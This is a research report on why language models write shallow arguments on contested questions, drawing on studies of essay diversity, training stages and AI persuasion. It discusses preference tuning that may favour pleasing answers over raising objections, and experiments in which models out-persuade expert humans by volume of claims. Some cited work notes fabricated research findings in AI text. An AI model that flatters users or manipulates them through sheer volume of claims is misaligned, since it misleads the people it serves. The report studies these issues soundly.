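# Sources of shallow argumentation in language models on contested questions

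## What makes an argument shallow, and what could cause it?

An argument is shallow when it rests on general or familiar reasons and does not answer the strongest objection to it. Large language models often write fluent, persuasive arguments that are shallow in this sense when people ask them about contested questions. These are questions on which informed people disagree and which no agreed method can settle, such as whether to raise the minimum wage, whether utilitarianism is right, or how elections ought to work. The models are programs trained on very large bodies of writing to predict what text comes next, then trained further to act as assistants. Researchers suspect that the shallowness comes from the text that models learn from, the later training that steers them toward answers people like, and weak reasoning about counterarguments.

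Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) work with nearly the same class of questions in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They call a question conceptual if nobody has access to the true answer and no method for finding it is widely accepted, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. Whether a chemical causes cancer is not a conceptual question, because experiments provide direct evidence. Many practical questions are only partly conceptual. For example, mathematicians can prove that certain requirements for a voting rule contradict one another, but they cannot prove which requirements a country should give up.

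### Two answers to one question

Under approval voting, each voter may vote for as many candidates as she likes, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Should it replace the ordinary system, in which each voter picks one? Here is a short answer in favour, modelled on a text in Cooper and colleagues' dataset:

> Yes. Approval voting is easy to understand and lets people vote honestly, with no need for tactics. It also keeps similar candidates from splitting the vote, so it encourages a wider field and a more representative democracy.

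And here is an answer that reaches the same conclusion:

> Yes, approval voting is better than giving each voter one vote when an election has one winner and at least three serious candidates. Suppose 65 of 100 voters dislike C but split between two similar candidates, 33 for A and 32 for B. With one vote each, C wins with 35. Under approval voting, A wins if three of B's supporters also approve A. The best objection is that voters still have to vote tactically. B's supporters have a reason not to approve A, since that may help A beat B, and if everyone approves only their favourite, C wins again. That is true, but at worst the result is the same as under the old system, and no voter has to abandon their favourite to keep C out.

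| Part | Shallow answer | Deep answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Approval voting is better | It is better where one seat has three or more serious contenders |
| Reason | Simplicity, honesty, a wider field | Two similar candidates need not hand victory to a third |
| Evidence | None | A count of 100 votes |
| Strongest objection | Absent; the answer asserts that tactics disappear | Voters may withhold second approvals, and the split returns |
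| Reply | None | Concedes the point, then shows how little it costs in this case |

The claim, or main argument, is the overall position an essay defends. Reasons, evidence and qualifications are sub-arguments. An objection is a counterargument, and the reply to it is a rebuttal. The deep answer could be deeper, since its evidence is invented arithmetic and real election results would test it better, but a reader who doubts it can tell which parts to challenge.

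The objection also comes from Cooper and colleagues' dataset, where it takes a narrower form. Alice likes A and B almost equally and hates C. If she is confident that C will lose, she does best to vote for A alone, although voting for both would express her views more honestly. Four human raters judged this critique almost entirely correct, but gave it overall scores of only 0.27 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. They separately scored how central the disputed point is to the position (0.33 to 0.50) and how well the critique succeeds against that point (0.55 to 0.94). The low centrality scores make sense because Alice's dilemma does not refute the arguments from simplicity and vote splitting. But if everyone reasons as Alice does, vote splitting returns, and the objection challenges the main reason for the reform. Finding the strongest objection therefore requires judging what a position depends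 on, as well as whether a criticism is correct.

### Depth, variety, persuasiveness and balance

Studies of model-written arguments often conflate depth with properties that are easier to count, such as variety. If five models all gave the deep answer above, word for word, every answer would be deep but the set would have no variety. Five different slogans for approval voting would be varied but shallow. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compare the variety of human and model essays and warn that they measured diversity, not quality.

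Persuasiveness depends on the audience, so the shallow answer may convince a reader who has never met Alice's problem but not one who knows it well. Balance concerns how much room and weight each side receives, so a list of three advantages and three drawbacks can be balanced even if none of the six points responds to another. The deep answer above takes a side and includes a hedge ("for elections with one winner"). Unlike "It depends on many factors", this hedge limits the claim to the cases where the reason applies.

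Argumentation theorists sorted most of these properties long before chatbots existed. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, surveyed the theories and merged them into the main academic scheme, which has three branches:

- Logical quality, or cogency: the premises are worth believing, they bear on the conclusion, and together they give enough reason to draw it.
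- Rhetorical quality, or effectiveness: the argument persuades its target audience. Credibility, emotional appeal, clear and fitting style and good order all contribute.
- Dialectical quality, or reasonableness: the argument helps to resolve the dispute in a way that the audience can accept.

One of their examples is the argument that the death penalty is wrong because everyone, including murderers, has an inalienable right to life, and an execution violates it. The logic seems sound and the wording is clear. A reader may still reject the premise, or accept it and think other considerations matter more.

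Depth is closest to what Wachsmuth and colleagues call global sufficiency, one component of dialectical quality. An argument is globally sufficient if it adequately rebuts the counterarguments its author could anticipate. It doesn't have to rebut every possible objection, since there may be infinitely many. People rarely meet even this relaxed standard. Three annotators scored short texts from online debate portals on a scale from 1 to 3. Of the 304 texts that all three accepted as arguments, 231 received the lowest score for global sufficiency, 72 the middle score and one the highest. The highest-scoring text opposed a ban on plastic water bottles and answered the objection about pollution by pointing to compostable bottles. Portal posts set a low standard for human argument, and the annotators agreed only weakly on this component, but people clearly write shallow arguments too.

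In the same corpus, global sufficiency and effectiveness had a correlation of 0.71 (1 would be a perfect match). So in text by human writers, arguments that the annotators found persuasive also tended to deal with objections. A reader used to such text has some reason to take a persuasive answer for a deep one, but the correlation may not hold for text from a model.

Ivanova and Gubelmann (2025) argue that research on argument quality has focused on dialectical concerns at the expense of logical ones. Their criticism applies to any definition of depth based on answering objections, since an argument can answer every objection its critics are likely to raise and still contain an invalid step. Depth in this sense is only one part of an argument's quality, and a deep argument still needs to be cogent.

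### How developers make an assistant

The suspected causes arise at different stages of a model's training, so the order of the stages matters. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute published its data, code and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

In pretraining, the first stage, developers repeatedly adjust the model to better predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports using up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text for this step. Two shorter rounds of training followed, the first on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and code, and the second on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues a text but does not yet behave like an assistant. For the version with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable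 numbers inside the model), training the base model took about 47 days, and the remaining stages, called post-training, took about nine.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines this as training the model on pairs of prompts and responses, still by predicting the next token, so that it learns to follow instructions and format its answers well. The model learns by imitating the example responses.

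Preference tuning instead uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model preferred one answer to the other. In the older method, developers train a reward model on many such pairs so that it can score any answer, then use reinforcement learning to train the assistant to write answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization, the method used for Olmo 3, trains the assistant directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

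The last stage is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. A fixed rule, such as a program that compares the model's final number with the answer key, replaces the reward model. Contested questions have no answer key. Ettinger and colleagues did include some prompts without checkable answers at this stage, but the method is best suited to mathematics and code.

Real training pipelines don't separate these stages so neatly. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes how the two main Olmo 3 assistants, one that reasons at length before answering and one that answers directly, share an early round of fine-tuning on reasoning examples before they branch. Ettinger and colleagues also put instructions and worked reasoning into the later part of base training to prepare the model for fine-tuning. A base model of this kind therefore reflects that preparation as well as ordinary human writing,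 so a test that compares the model before and after fine-tuning can't fully separate the effects of the two stages.

### Three explanations and what each predicts

Models may argue shallowly because their training text lacks better arguments. *Toward Reasonable Parrots*, a position paper by Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues (2025), holds that models repeat whatever is popular enough in their training data and so treat popularity as if it were truth. If most writing on approval voting repeats the same few advantages, a model that predicts such writing will repeat them too. The strict version of this explanation predicts that neither the base model nor the assistant can produce the missing argument, whatever the prompt and however many times it is sampled. A milder version, in which the good argument is merely rare in the text, predicts that it will be rare in the answers but should appear with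 enough sampling. The strict version is hard to prove, because a failure to find an argument may only mean that nobody has found the right prompt. Cooper and colleagues presume that the pretraining text contains both good and bad reasoning about such questions, and that the difficulty may lie in drawing out the good reasoning.

Suppose instead that preference tuning is to blame. Then the base model has the argument and the tuned model does not offer it. Cooper and colleagues suggest two ways this might come about. Training a model to please its users can worsen its judgement, and safety training could make it worse at questioning widely accepted ideas, which is a large part of philosophy. Kim and colleagues similarly suggest that training may favour safe and broadly acceptable responses. These are conjectures about a mechanism, but the mechanism is easy to write down. Developers usually penalise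 the tuned model for straying far from the model it started as, and under that penalty the ideal result of tuning is

p_tuned(y) ∝ p_start(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

where y is an answer, r(y) its reward and β the weight of the penalty. Say the starting model raises the tactical objection in 10% of its answers, and those answers earn a reward lower by 2β than the rest. Their odds fall by a factor of e², about 7.4, and the objection now turns up in about 1.5% of answers. Someone who asks once will almost never see it, though the model can still write it. An answer whose starting probability is zero stays at zero whatever its reward, which is where the strict data explanation parts company with this one. Actual training only approximates the formula.

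Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, similarly distinguishes capability from disposition. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to become capable of good philosophy more or less by default, and worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it. He works at Anthropic, an AI developer, but writes for himself, and mostly about future systems. Training stages other than preference tuning could also affect disposition. An undated blog post, *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research*, raises the same suspicion about reinforcement learning on checkable answers, suggesting that it may suppress ideas without deleting them. Its author knew of no evaluation that compared checkpoints on philosophical work.

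The remaining explanation is weak reasoning. A model may have met Alice's problem in its training text and be free to mention it, yet fail to recognise how it affects the case for approval voting. Such a model should handle an objection badly even when the user supplies it. Asked to reply to Alice's dilemma, it might repeat that voters can express themselves honestly, or abandon its position when a small concession would have been enough. Musi and colleagues cite earlier work in which models struggled to recognise valid counterarguments without also changing their fundamental position. High scores on standard reasoning tests do not rule out weak reasoning of this kind. Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026) point out in *ArgBench* that widely used reasoning tests consist of tasks with one correct answer, whereas argumentation deals with conflicting perspectives.

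Weak reasoning and missing data can both lead a model to leave an objection out of an unprompted answer. Supplying the objection helps distinguish these causes. If the model then replies well, its reasoning was probably good enough, and the problem was that it failed to raise the objection itself. The causes can also combine, and the main one may differ between topics such as voting rules and the ethics of abortion.

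### Some of it may be intended

Developers may want assistants to give balanced, hedged answers by default. An assistant serves people with opposing convictions, so a company has reasons not to let it campaign for one side. In April 2025, Musi and colleagues asked ChatGPT how a child could convince her parents to buy a new smartphone, and it gave a one-sided plan for persuading them. When they asked whether a child should buy a new iPhone, it said the answer depends on age, maturity, needs and the family's values and finances. This is only two queries, and Musi and colleagues call the example anecdotal, but it fits an assistant that hedges by default and will argue one side to help a user reach a goal.

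Training models to be concise could make their arguments shallower, because a sixty-word answer has little room for an objection and a reply. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, chose the preference data for their direct-answer model partly to encourage concise responses, since users dislike needless length.

This reading predicts much the same contrast between base and tuned models as the preference-tuning explanation, because a developer who wants hedged answers would use preference tuning to get them. The two explanations should differ in what they predict when a user makes a direct request. If the hedging is only a default, a user who asks for the best defence of approval voting, objections included, should get it easily. A wish for balance also explains a missing verdict much better than a missing rebuttal, since an even-handed answer could set out Alice's dilemma, explain that the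 worst case is no worse than the present system, and leave the reader to decide.

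## How varied and specific are the arguments that models write?

Showing that models usually argue shallowly requires comparing many of their answers with what people write on the same questions, because a few examples like the answer on approval voting can't establish a general pattern. Kim and colleagues made this comparison with 1,487 essays by people and 23,381 by models. The models repeated one another far more than the people did, and their reasons tended to be more general.

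### How the comparison works

Most of the human essays come from Room for Debate, a New York Times feature that ended in 2018, in which several invited writers each answered the same question in about 350 words. The study uses 1,039 essays from 195 of these debates. The other 448 essays are commissioned replies in 61 forums of the magazine Boston Review, with a median length of 1,150 words. Kim and colleagues left out debates whose answer would probably change within a year, because the training data of a model writing in 2026 would include the outcome.

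GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7 wrote essays on the same questions. In the default condition, each model received only the debate question and instructions to write a public-facing essay grounded in evidence and reasoning, as if writing on the day the debate appeared. It had no web search. In a second condition, the models had to produce a deliberately varied set of essays, and in a third, they received a sketch of one of the human writers.

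A smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash, then stated each essay's main argument in one sentence and listed its sub-arguments. It also compared pairs of arguments from the same debate and labelled each pair equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. Kim and colleagues count the first two labels as a match. For example, two essays on overfishing match because they overlap strongly: both proposed shifting demand toward species lower in the food chain, and one also proposed regulation and transparency. Two essays on veganism overlapped only weakly, so they don't match. Both warned that the diet doesn't suit everyone, but one held that most people can manage it with enough knowledge and supplements, while the other stressed biological differences between people.

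An argument is unique if it matches no other argument from its own group in the same debate. Simply counting unique arguments would be unfair to large groups, since nine writers have more chances to repeat one another than five do. Kim and colleagues therefore calculate what would happen if they drew the same number of arguments, m, from each group:

U_m(G) = (1/|G|) × Σ_i [ C(|G| − 1 − d_i, m − 1) / C(|G| − 1, m − 1) ]

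Here |G| is the number of arguments in the group, d_i is the number of matches argument i has, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction inside the sum is the probability that, if argument i is drawn, none of its matches are drawn with it.

When five arguments are drawn from a group of nine, each drawn argument appears with four of the other eight. There are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to pick those four. If an argument has one match, C(7, 4) = 35 of those ways leave out the match, so the argument counts as 0.5. An argument with no match counts as 1, and one with two matches counts as 15/70, or about 0.21. If two of the nine match each other and the other seven match nothing, the group's unique rate is (7 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) / 9, or 89%. If five models all make the same main argument, their rate is zero.

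For main arguments, m is five, or the number of human writers if there were fewer. Each model answered a newspaper question as many times as there were human writers. Kim and colleagues then kept one representative answer per model, the most central essay in its largest group of equivalent ones, rather than a random answer. If a model defends one position four times and another once, the odd answer drops out of the comparison, whereas an unusual human essay stays in. The default results therefore measure how alike the models' typical answers are, and are less informative about the full range of answers that one model gives when asked repeatedly.

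### What the models said by default

| Share of arguments that are unique | Human essays | Default model essays |
|---|---|---|
| Main arguments, newspaper debates | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Main arguments, longer forums | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Sub-arguments under one main argument, newspaper debates | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Sub-arguments under one main argument, longer forums | 42.2% | 16.3% |

In the newspaper debates, about two thirds of the humans' main arguments were unique, compared with roughly one in thirty of the models'. The gap was smaller in the longer forums, but the human rate was still higher in 58 of the 61.

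One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models answered that people should keep up the hygiene that prevents disease but stop anxiously pursuing sterility. Two of the nine human writers said something similar. Other writers argued that standards of hygiene differ between cultures, that religious purification is a search for the sacred, or that the country needs better handwashing. Another debate was about what Silicon Valley's growing influence in Washington would bring. Every model began its main argument with "While" and weighed more modern government services against a threat to democratic accountability.

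In the newspaper debates, 77% of the models' arguments matched something that at least one human writer had said. The models might agree with each other because they all found the best available argument, but the human writers, who presumably reasoned well too, did not converge on it. On questions without an agreed answer, a reader who consults several models will mostly find the same position, and may mistake this for independent confirmation.

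People who defend the same position can still give different reasons, so Kim and colleagues also compared sub-arguments. They used 16 newspaper debates in which all five models and at least three human writers shared a main argument. People's essays contained 4.6 sub-arguments on average and models' essays contained 4.4, but the models' sub-arguments were far more often repeats. No developer's model differed much from the others. MiniMax differed most, but only 9.1% of its reasons were absent from the other four models' essays. For Gemini, the figure was 1.6%.

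These rates depend on what counts as a repeat. If only equivalent sub-arguments count, the unique rate rises to 94.9% for people and 60.6% for models. So most of the models' reasons shared a core idea but differed in scope or detail. The gap between people and models is 34 percentage points under this strict rule and 32 under the loose one, so it depends less on the matching rule than either percentage does. Under the strict rule, the gap is about as large in the longer forums. The sample is small, though, and by design people and models agreed on the conclusion in all 16 debates.

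### A weaker stance is not always a worse one

In the 97 newspaper debates with two clear sides, the judge model also labelled how firmly each essay took a side. It found a strong stance in 76.1% of human essays and 63.4% of default model essays. It labelled 7.2% of the human essays and 9.4% of the model essays neutral. So a model asked to write an opinion essay nearly always takes a side, but it qualifies its position more often than a person does. The models were also somewhat more likely than people to support the proposition in the question (56.1% against 49.7%).

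Under the labelling instructions, a position was weak if the writer hedged it noticeably or limited its scope. The deep answer on approval voting limits its claim, so it might well receive the label "weak support", while the shallow answer would count as strong. The 13-point gap therefore reflects both empty hedges and useful qualifications, in unknown proportions. To check the labels, one of the researchers independently labelled only 20 essays, and agreed with the judge on 70% of them.

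### General reasons and named cases

Kim and colleagues also compared the reasons people and models gave by grouping equivalent sub-arguments from the 16 debates into clusters. Of the human sub-arguments, 85.5% matched no other, compared with only 46.6% of the models'. Nearly all the models' remaining sub-arguments were in clusters written mostly or entirely by models. The researchers then had Gemini 3 Flash contrast human and model sub-arguments without telling it which were which. In its comparison, people tended to refer to a particular case, cause or measure, while models tended to refer to abstract concepts, unnamed research and institutional principles.

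One human writer used Hurricane Sandy to show that the authorities had neglected flood protection. Another wrote that over half of federal prisoners were serving time for drug offences, and blamed federal drug enforcement. By contrast, Claude wrote that "research indicates" sex offenders reoffend less than other felons, but named no research. GPT proposed making crime laboratories independent of police and prosecutors to protect analysts from pressure and bias. Gemini argued for a global framework to guarantee surrogate mothers comprehensive medical care.

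A reader can look up the prison figure and find that it is wrong or out of date, but she has nothing to look up when a model writes only "research indicates." Kim and colleagues say that general frameworks of this kind are hard to falsify, and this is the closest their study comes to measuring shallowness.

Still, general reasons aren't always weaker. On cybersecurity, a human writer argued that companies could prevent breaches with complex passwords and frequent software updates, while MiniMax argued that a breach harms many people besides the company responsible. The human reason is more concrete, but only MiniMax's explains why companies neglect such cheap measures, since a company that bears only part of the damage has less reason to prevent it. That may matter more to someone deciding whether government should impose security rules. A deep answer would use both reasons. GPT's proposal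 for crime laboratories is fairly specific, although Kim and colleagues list it as an example of abstraction.

Some of the vagueness may come from the set-up. The models could not search the web, and the prompt forbade them to cite anything published after the debate, a rule that is easy to obey by leaving out names and dates. Kim and colleagues did not test whether models become more specific when they can look things up or when the prompt asks for named cases. They also did not have people count the reasons of each kind in the essays, so the only evidence for the contrast is a model's summary and a handful of examples.

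Another sign that models' reasons are general is that they transfer easily from one side to the other. Kim and colleagues compared essays that took opposite positions in 26 two-sided debates, using model essays from the condition that asked for variety. Opposed model essays shared 12.7% of their sub-arguments, compared with 6.5% for opposed human essays. On doping in sport, for example, one model essay argued that testing favours wealthy athletes, who can afford drugs that escape detection. An essay on the other side argued that legal doping would favour wealthy nations with better drugs. Unequal access is a real concern, but it can't settle the question until somebody works out which policy makes the inequality worse. Under the strict matching rule, the difference nearly disappears (0.7% against 0.5%), so opposed model essays share themes rather than whole reasons.

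### Giving the model a position to defend

If models write generic essays only because nobody has told them what to argue, a specific assignment should help. In the position-guided condition, each model received one human writer's main argument, an anonymised biography and a description of the writer's tone, then wrote an essay as that person.

When Kim and colleagues had five models write as the same person, only 6.8% of the models' sub-arguments were unique, which is unsurprising because the models had the same instructions. When each model wrote as different people, the average rose to 18.4%, ranging from 15.3% for GPT to 22.2% for MiniMax. This was still well below the human rate of 41.0%.

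The guidance also did little to get the models to use the human writers' reasons. Kim and colleagues measured the overlap between human and model sub-arguments in both directions and averaged the two. The average was 43.8% for default essays and 42.9% for guided ones, though under the strict rule it rose from 9.7% to 12.8%. Individual models reproduced 37% to 44% of a writer's sub-arguments by default and 44% to 47% with guidance.

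This result counts against the idea that sameness is merely a cautious default, because the model had a position to defend and still used much the same reasons. But the test was harder than it looks, because all the human writers compared within a debate shared a main argument, so the sketches differed mostly in biography and tone. A biography might say that someone is a public defender without mentioning the case that convinced her. The study also lacked a useful comparison with human ghostwriters working from the same sketches. Finally, the prompt asked for a faithful imitation of a writer, not for the strongest and most specific defence of a view.

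### The order of paragraphs

The model essays were also similar in structure. The judge model labelled what each paragraph did, such as stating the thesis, supporting it or proposing a course of action. Model essays more often opened with the thesis, then supported it and closed with a proposal. In human newspaper essays, a supporting paragraph was followed by another supporting paragraph 50.5% of the time and by a proposal 12.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% and 29.4% in default model essays. The difference in continued support was larger in the forums with longer essays (54.5% for humans and 29.7% for models), so the 350-word limit doesn't fully explain why models move on from support sooner.

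Position guidance barely changed how the models wrote. The judge classed 89.1% of paragraphs in guided essays as argumentation, where each sentence supports a conclusion, compared with 71.5% of human paragraphs. People more often explained how something works or described what had happened.

Moving on to a proposal after one paragraph of support leaves less room to develop a reason, which is consistent with shallow argument. However, the labels for what a paragraph does are the least reliable in the study. Two of the researchers gave a paragraph exactly the same labels only 54.2% of the time, and the judge matched their agreed labels 51.3% of the time. The judge did much better at telling argumentation from explanation and storytelling, matching the agreed labels for 91.5% of paragraphs.

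### Could the method have produced the gap?

A model judged whether arguments matched, and its mistakes might make essays look more alike than they are. Two researchers checked 100 pairs of main arguments by hand. The model agreed with each researcher 93% of the time on whether a pair matched, and the researchers agreed with each other 90% of the time. Agreement on the exact label was lower, between 63% and 72%.

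Random errors of this size can't explain the main result. Suppose five models had made five different arguments and the judge wrongly matched 7% of pairs. Each argument appears in four pairs, so it would escape a false match with probability 0.93⁴, or about 75%. The measured unique rate would then be near 75%, but it was 3.4%. A systematic error is harder to exclude. The judge might reduce model essays to similar one-sentence summaries because the essays share a style. The researchers checked the summaries of 30 human-written essays and found no errors, but this check included no model essays.

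The choice of human writers matters more. Editors picked the contributors to these debates, and a debate feature needs people who disagree or bring different expertise. The models were not selected this way. Nine randomly chosen people, or nine columnists writing without knowledge of each other, would probably repeat one another more than nine invited contributors do. So the study shows that models produce less variety than human experts chosen by an editor, which is a high standard, but it doesn't establish how models compare with the average person. The position-guided essays reduce this worry because the models received the contributors' own roles, but as noted, those roles may have carried too little information.

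The main finding holds under other checks. The gap also appears in recent forums that some of the models could not have seen in training. Asking models for varied essays narrows the gap, but the essays still miss some of the human arguments.

### What people think of the quality

Kim and colleagues did not ask people to grade the essays. Using a model would cost less, but its grades could be unreliable. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human drafts of literature reviews first for quality, while a model judge rated the human drafts 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490, on a scale like the one used for chess players. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) reports that three leading models gave undergraduate essays the same degree class as human markers only about half the time, and that they rewarded style over substance.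 Deciding whether two sentences make the same point is easier than judging quality, so these failures don't directly apply to matching arguments.

Human raters often prefer the model's writing. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write opinion paragraphs on political propositions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the same person's views, and the person could edit it. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs were AI-assisted rated those paragraphs 23.4 points more informative and 9.5 points clearer on a 100-point scale. The writers preferred the AI version in 63% of cases. Readers' ratings of the AI-assisted paragraphs also varied less on 22 of 29 measures, which is consistent with the finding that model text is more uniform.

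Those readers thought that the AI-assisted writers were more confident and 4.5 points more extreme, whereas Kim and colleagues found that models take weaker stances. The two results are compatible. In Röttger and colleagues' study, the model wrote up an opinion that somebody already held, and its text was compared with a paragraph by an ordinary member of the public. In the debate essays, the model chose its own position and was compared with an invited commentator. A model may well sound firmer than an ordinary member of the public and more guarded than a commentator. The choice of comparison could also explain some of the advantage in quality, since AI assistance changed readers' impressions most where the person's own paragraph was weak.

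Experts sometimes prefer models' answers as well. An abstract on TaxProf Blog describes a blind test in which sixteen American law professors compared short answers to contract law questions, some written by models and some by fellow professors. They preferred the models' answers in about 75% of the comparisons. But contract law has doctrines and accepted standards for judging an answer, so this result doesn't show that a model can argue well on questions where no agreed standard exists.

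Philosophy is closer to the contested questions in this report. In *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025) followed 16 philosophy scholars and students for three years, interviewing them annually and having them rate anonymised answers by people and by an AI. The participants found the AI good at formal logic and at reproducing knowledge, but consistently weak in originality and in dialectical reasoning (raising and answering objections). Shallow arguments would have the same faults. However, the group was small, and in the interviews the participants knew they were discussing an AI, which may have made them look harder for weaknesses.

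Raters also differ in what they notice. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers with graduate training in writing strongly preferred human literary prose to text from prompted models, while general readers rated the AI text higher for quality. The trained readers agreed moderately (0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), and the general readers hardly at all (0.08). Averaging untrained readers' judgements of essays could hide a similar division, though this study tested literary prose rather than argument.

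*A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025) used only two argumentative texts, one by a person and one by a model. About 54% of the evaluators preferred the human text and about 25% the AI text. Those who preferred the human text complained that the AI text lacked concrete evidence and depth, but they mistook off-topic passages in the human text for smooth reasoning. Those who thought the AI text was at least as good praised its logic and clear structure, but they mistook some fabricated findings for real research data, and specific details make an argument deeper only if they are true.

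## Why do models out-persuade experts if their arguments are shallow?

Models' arguments earn good ratings and also change minds. In text conversations, models are more persuasive than champion debaters and professional fundraisers, which is surprising because the reasons in their essays are general and repetitive. Part of the explanation is that a model writes about five times as much as a person in the same exchange. The experiments also measured how far people's opinions moved, which can be a long way even if nobody answers the strongest objection.

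### Experts against models

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments comprising 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The persuaders were either leading models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, or humans: ordinary members of the public, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters chose their issues, prepared in advance, practised on real participants and could win £1,000 bonuses. The median canvasser had already held about 10,000 conversations.

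In the first three experiments, each conversation was about one of ten British policy positions and typically lasted 14 minutes. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a model. They rated their agreement with the position on three 100-point scales before and after the conversation, and the researchers averaged the three ratings. A control group talked to a model about something non-political, which matters because people's answers can drift simply because they are asked the same question twice.

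The persuasive effect is the difference in final attitude between people who talked to a persuader and the control group, after adjusting for the issue, people's starting attitudes and how many conversations they had already had. For example, if both groups start at 45, and the group that talks to a persuader ends at 60 while the control group ends at 46, the effect is 14 points. The models' effect in the first two experiments was about that large, at 13.9 points.

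| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before a message | Effect compared with the unrestricted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 points lower |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points lower |
| Model held to human length and speed | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points lower |
| Unrestricted model | 294 | Under 1 second | – |

The coached debaters had a tool that let them practise against the model, review their past results and see what the model would have said at key moments. They still lost to it, but they tied with a model that wrote at roughly their own length and speed. In the third experiment, the professional canvassers moved attitudes by 6.9 points, 5.9 fewer than the models.

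In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised money for this charity for seven years, so the comparison was not biased against them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may be weak evidence about real donations.

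The donation result also does little to explain why models persuade. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two earlier experiments in which telling models to supply facts about an issue changed attitudes more than other instructions did, but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign a petition. Across the strategies, a strategy's effect on attitudes was not reliably correlated with its effect on signing (0.18). Whatever explains how models change opinions may therefore not explain how they get people to donate.

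### Slowing the model down

The restricted model gives the best evidence on what causes the advantage, because chance decided which participants talked to it. Setting its speed was easy, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore reset the requested length every day:

ℓ_t = (E − p_t × M_t) / (1 − p_t)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M_t is the model's average so far, and p_t is the share of the planned conversations already collected. If E is 51 words and the model averaged 60 over the first 40% of conversations, it is asked for (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words from then on. This adjustment matches average length over the whole experiment, so single messages could still be much longer or shorter than a debater's.

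Because assignment was random, it is safe to conclude that the limits caused the drop in persuasion. It is less clear which limit mattered, because length and speed changed together. The effect of length is also hard to interpret. A longer message can hold more facts, but it can also explain one point more fully, answer more objections, or just make its writer seem more knowledgeable.

Fast, long messages may also leave people less time to think of objections. If that were the main reason, the models' effect should probably fade faster than the humans', since opinions formed without much scrutiny tend to be less stable. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. Both effects had mostly disappeared, but the models' had not faded faster.

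At equal length, the models were about as persuasive as coached debaters, which partly resolves the puzzle. Their win at full length therefore doesn't show that their arguments were better or worse. The set-up may also have slowed the humans more than ordinary messaging would, because they could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

### Is it the number of claims?

Hackenburg and colleagues think models out-persuade experts by making more factual claims. An unrestricted model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted one. Across 13 groups of human and model persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no reliable difference between models and people.

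This part of the evidence is correlational, because the number of claims wasn't randomly assigned and groups that made more claims also differed in other ways. Hackenburg and colleagues did find that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words, which counts against the idea that length alone is enough. The restricted model made about 1.7 times as many claims per word as the unrestricted one (12 claims in 55-word messages against 37 in 294-word messages, if the number of messages was similar), but it still persuaded less. On this account, the total number of claims matters, and making more claims per word doesn't compensate for making fewer overall.

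Participants' ratings fit the same account. With the limits in place, their ratings of how strong the model's arguments were and how much they learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how well the model understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only six or seven points. But participants gave these ratings after the conversation, when those who had changed their minds had a reason to call the arguments strong.

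An earlier study comes closer to testing the role of information directly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models talk to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, and randomly assigned each conversation one of eight instructions. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved attitudes by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's own views first all worked less well than giving facts.

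Instructing models to use facts made them more persuasive, and the claims themselves are a likely but unproven reason. Across the eight instructions, the number of claims correlated with persuasion at 0.76, with a very wide margin of error (0.05 to 0.99), and each extra claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion.

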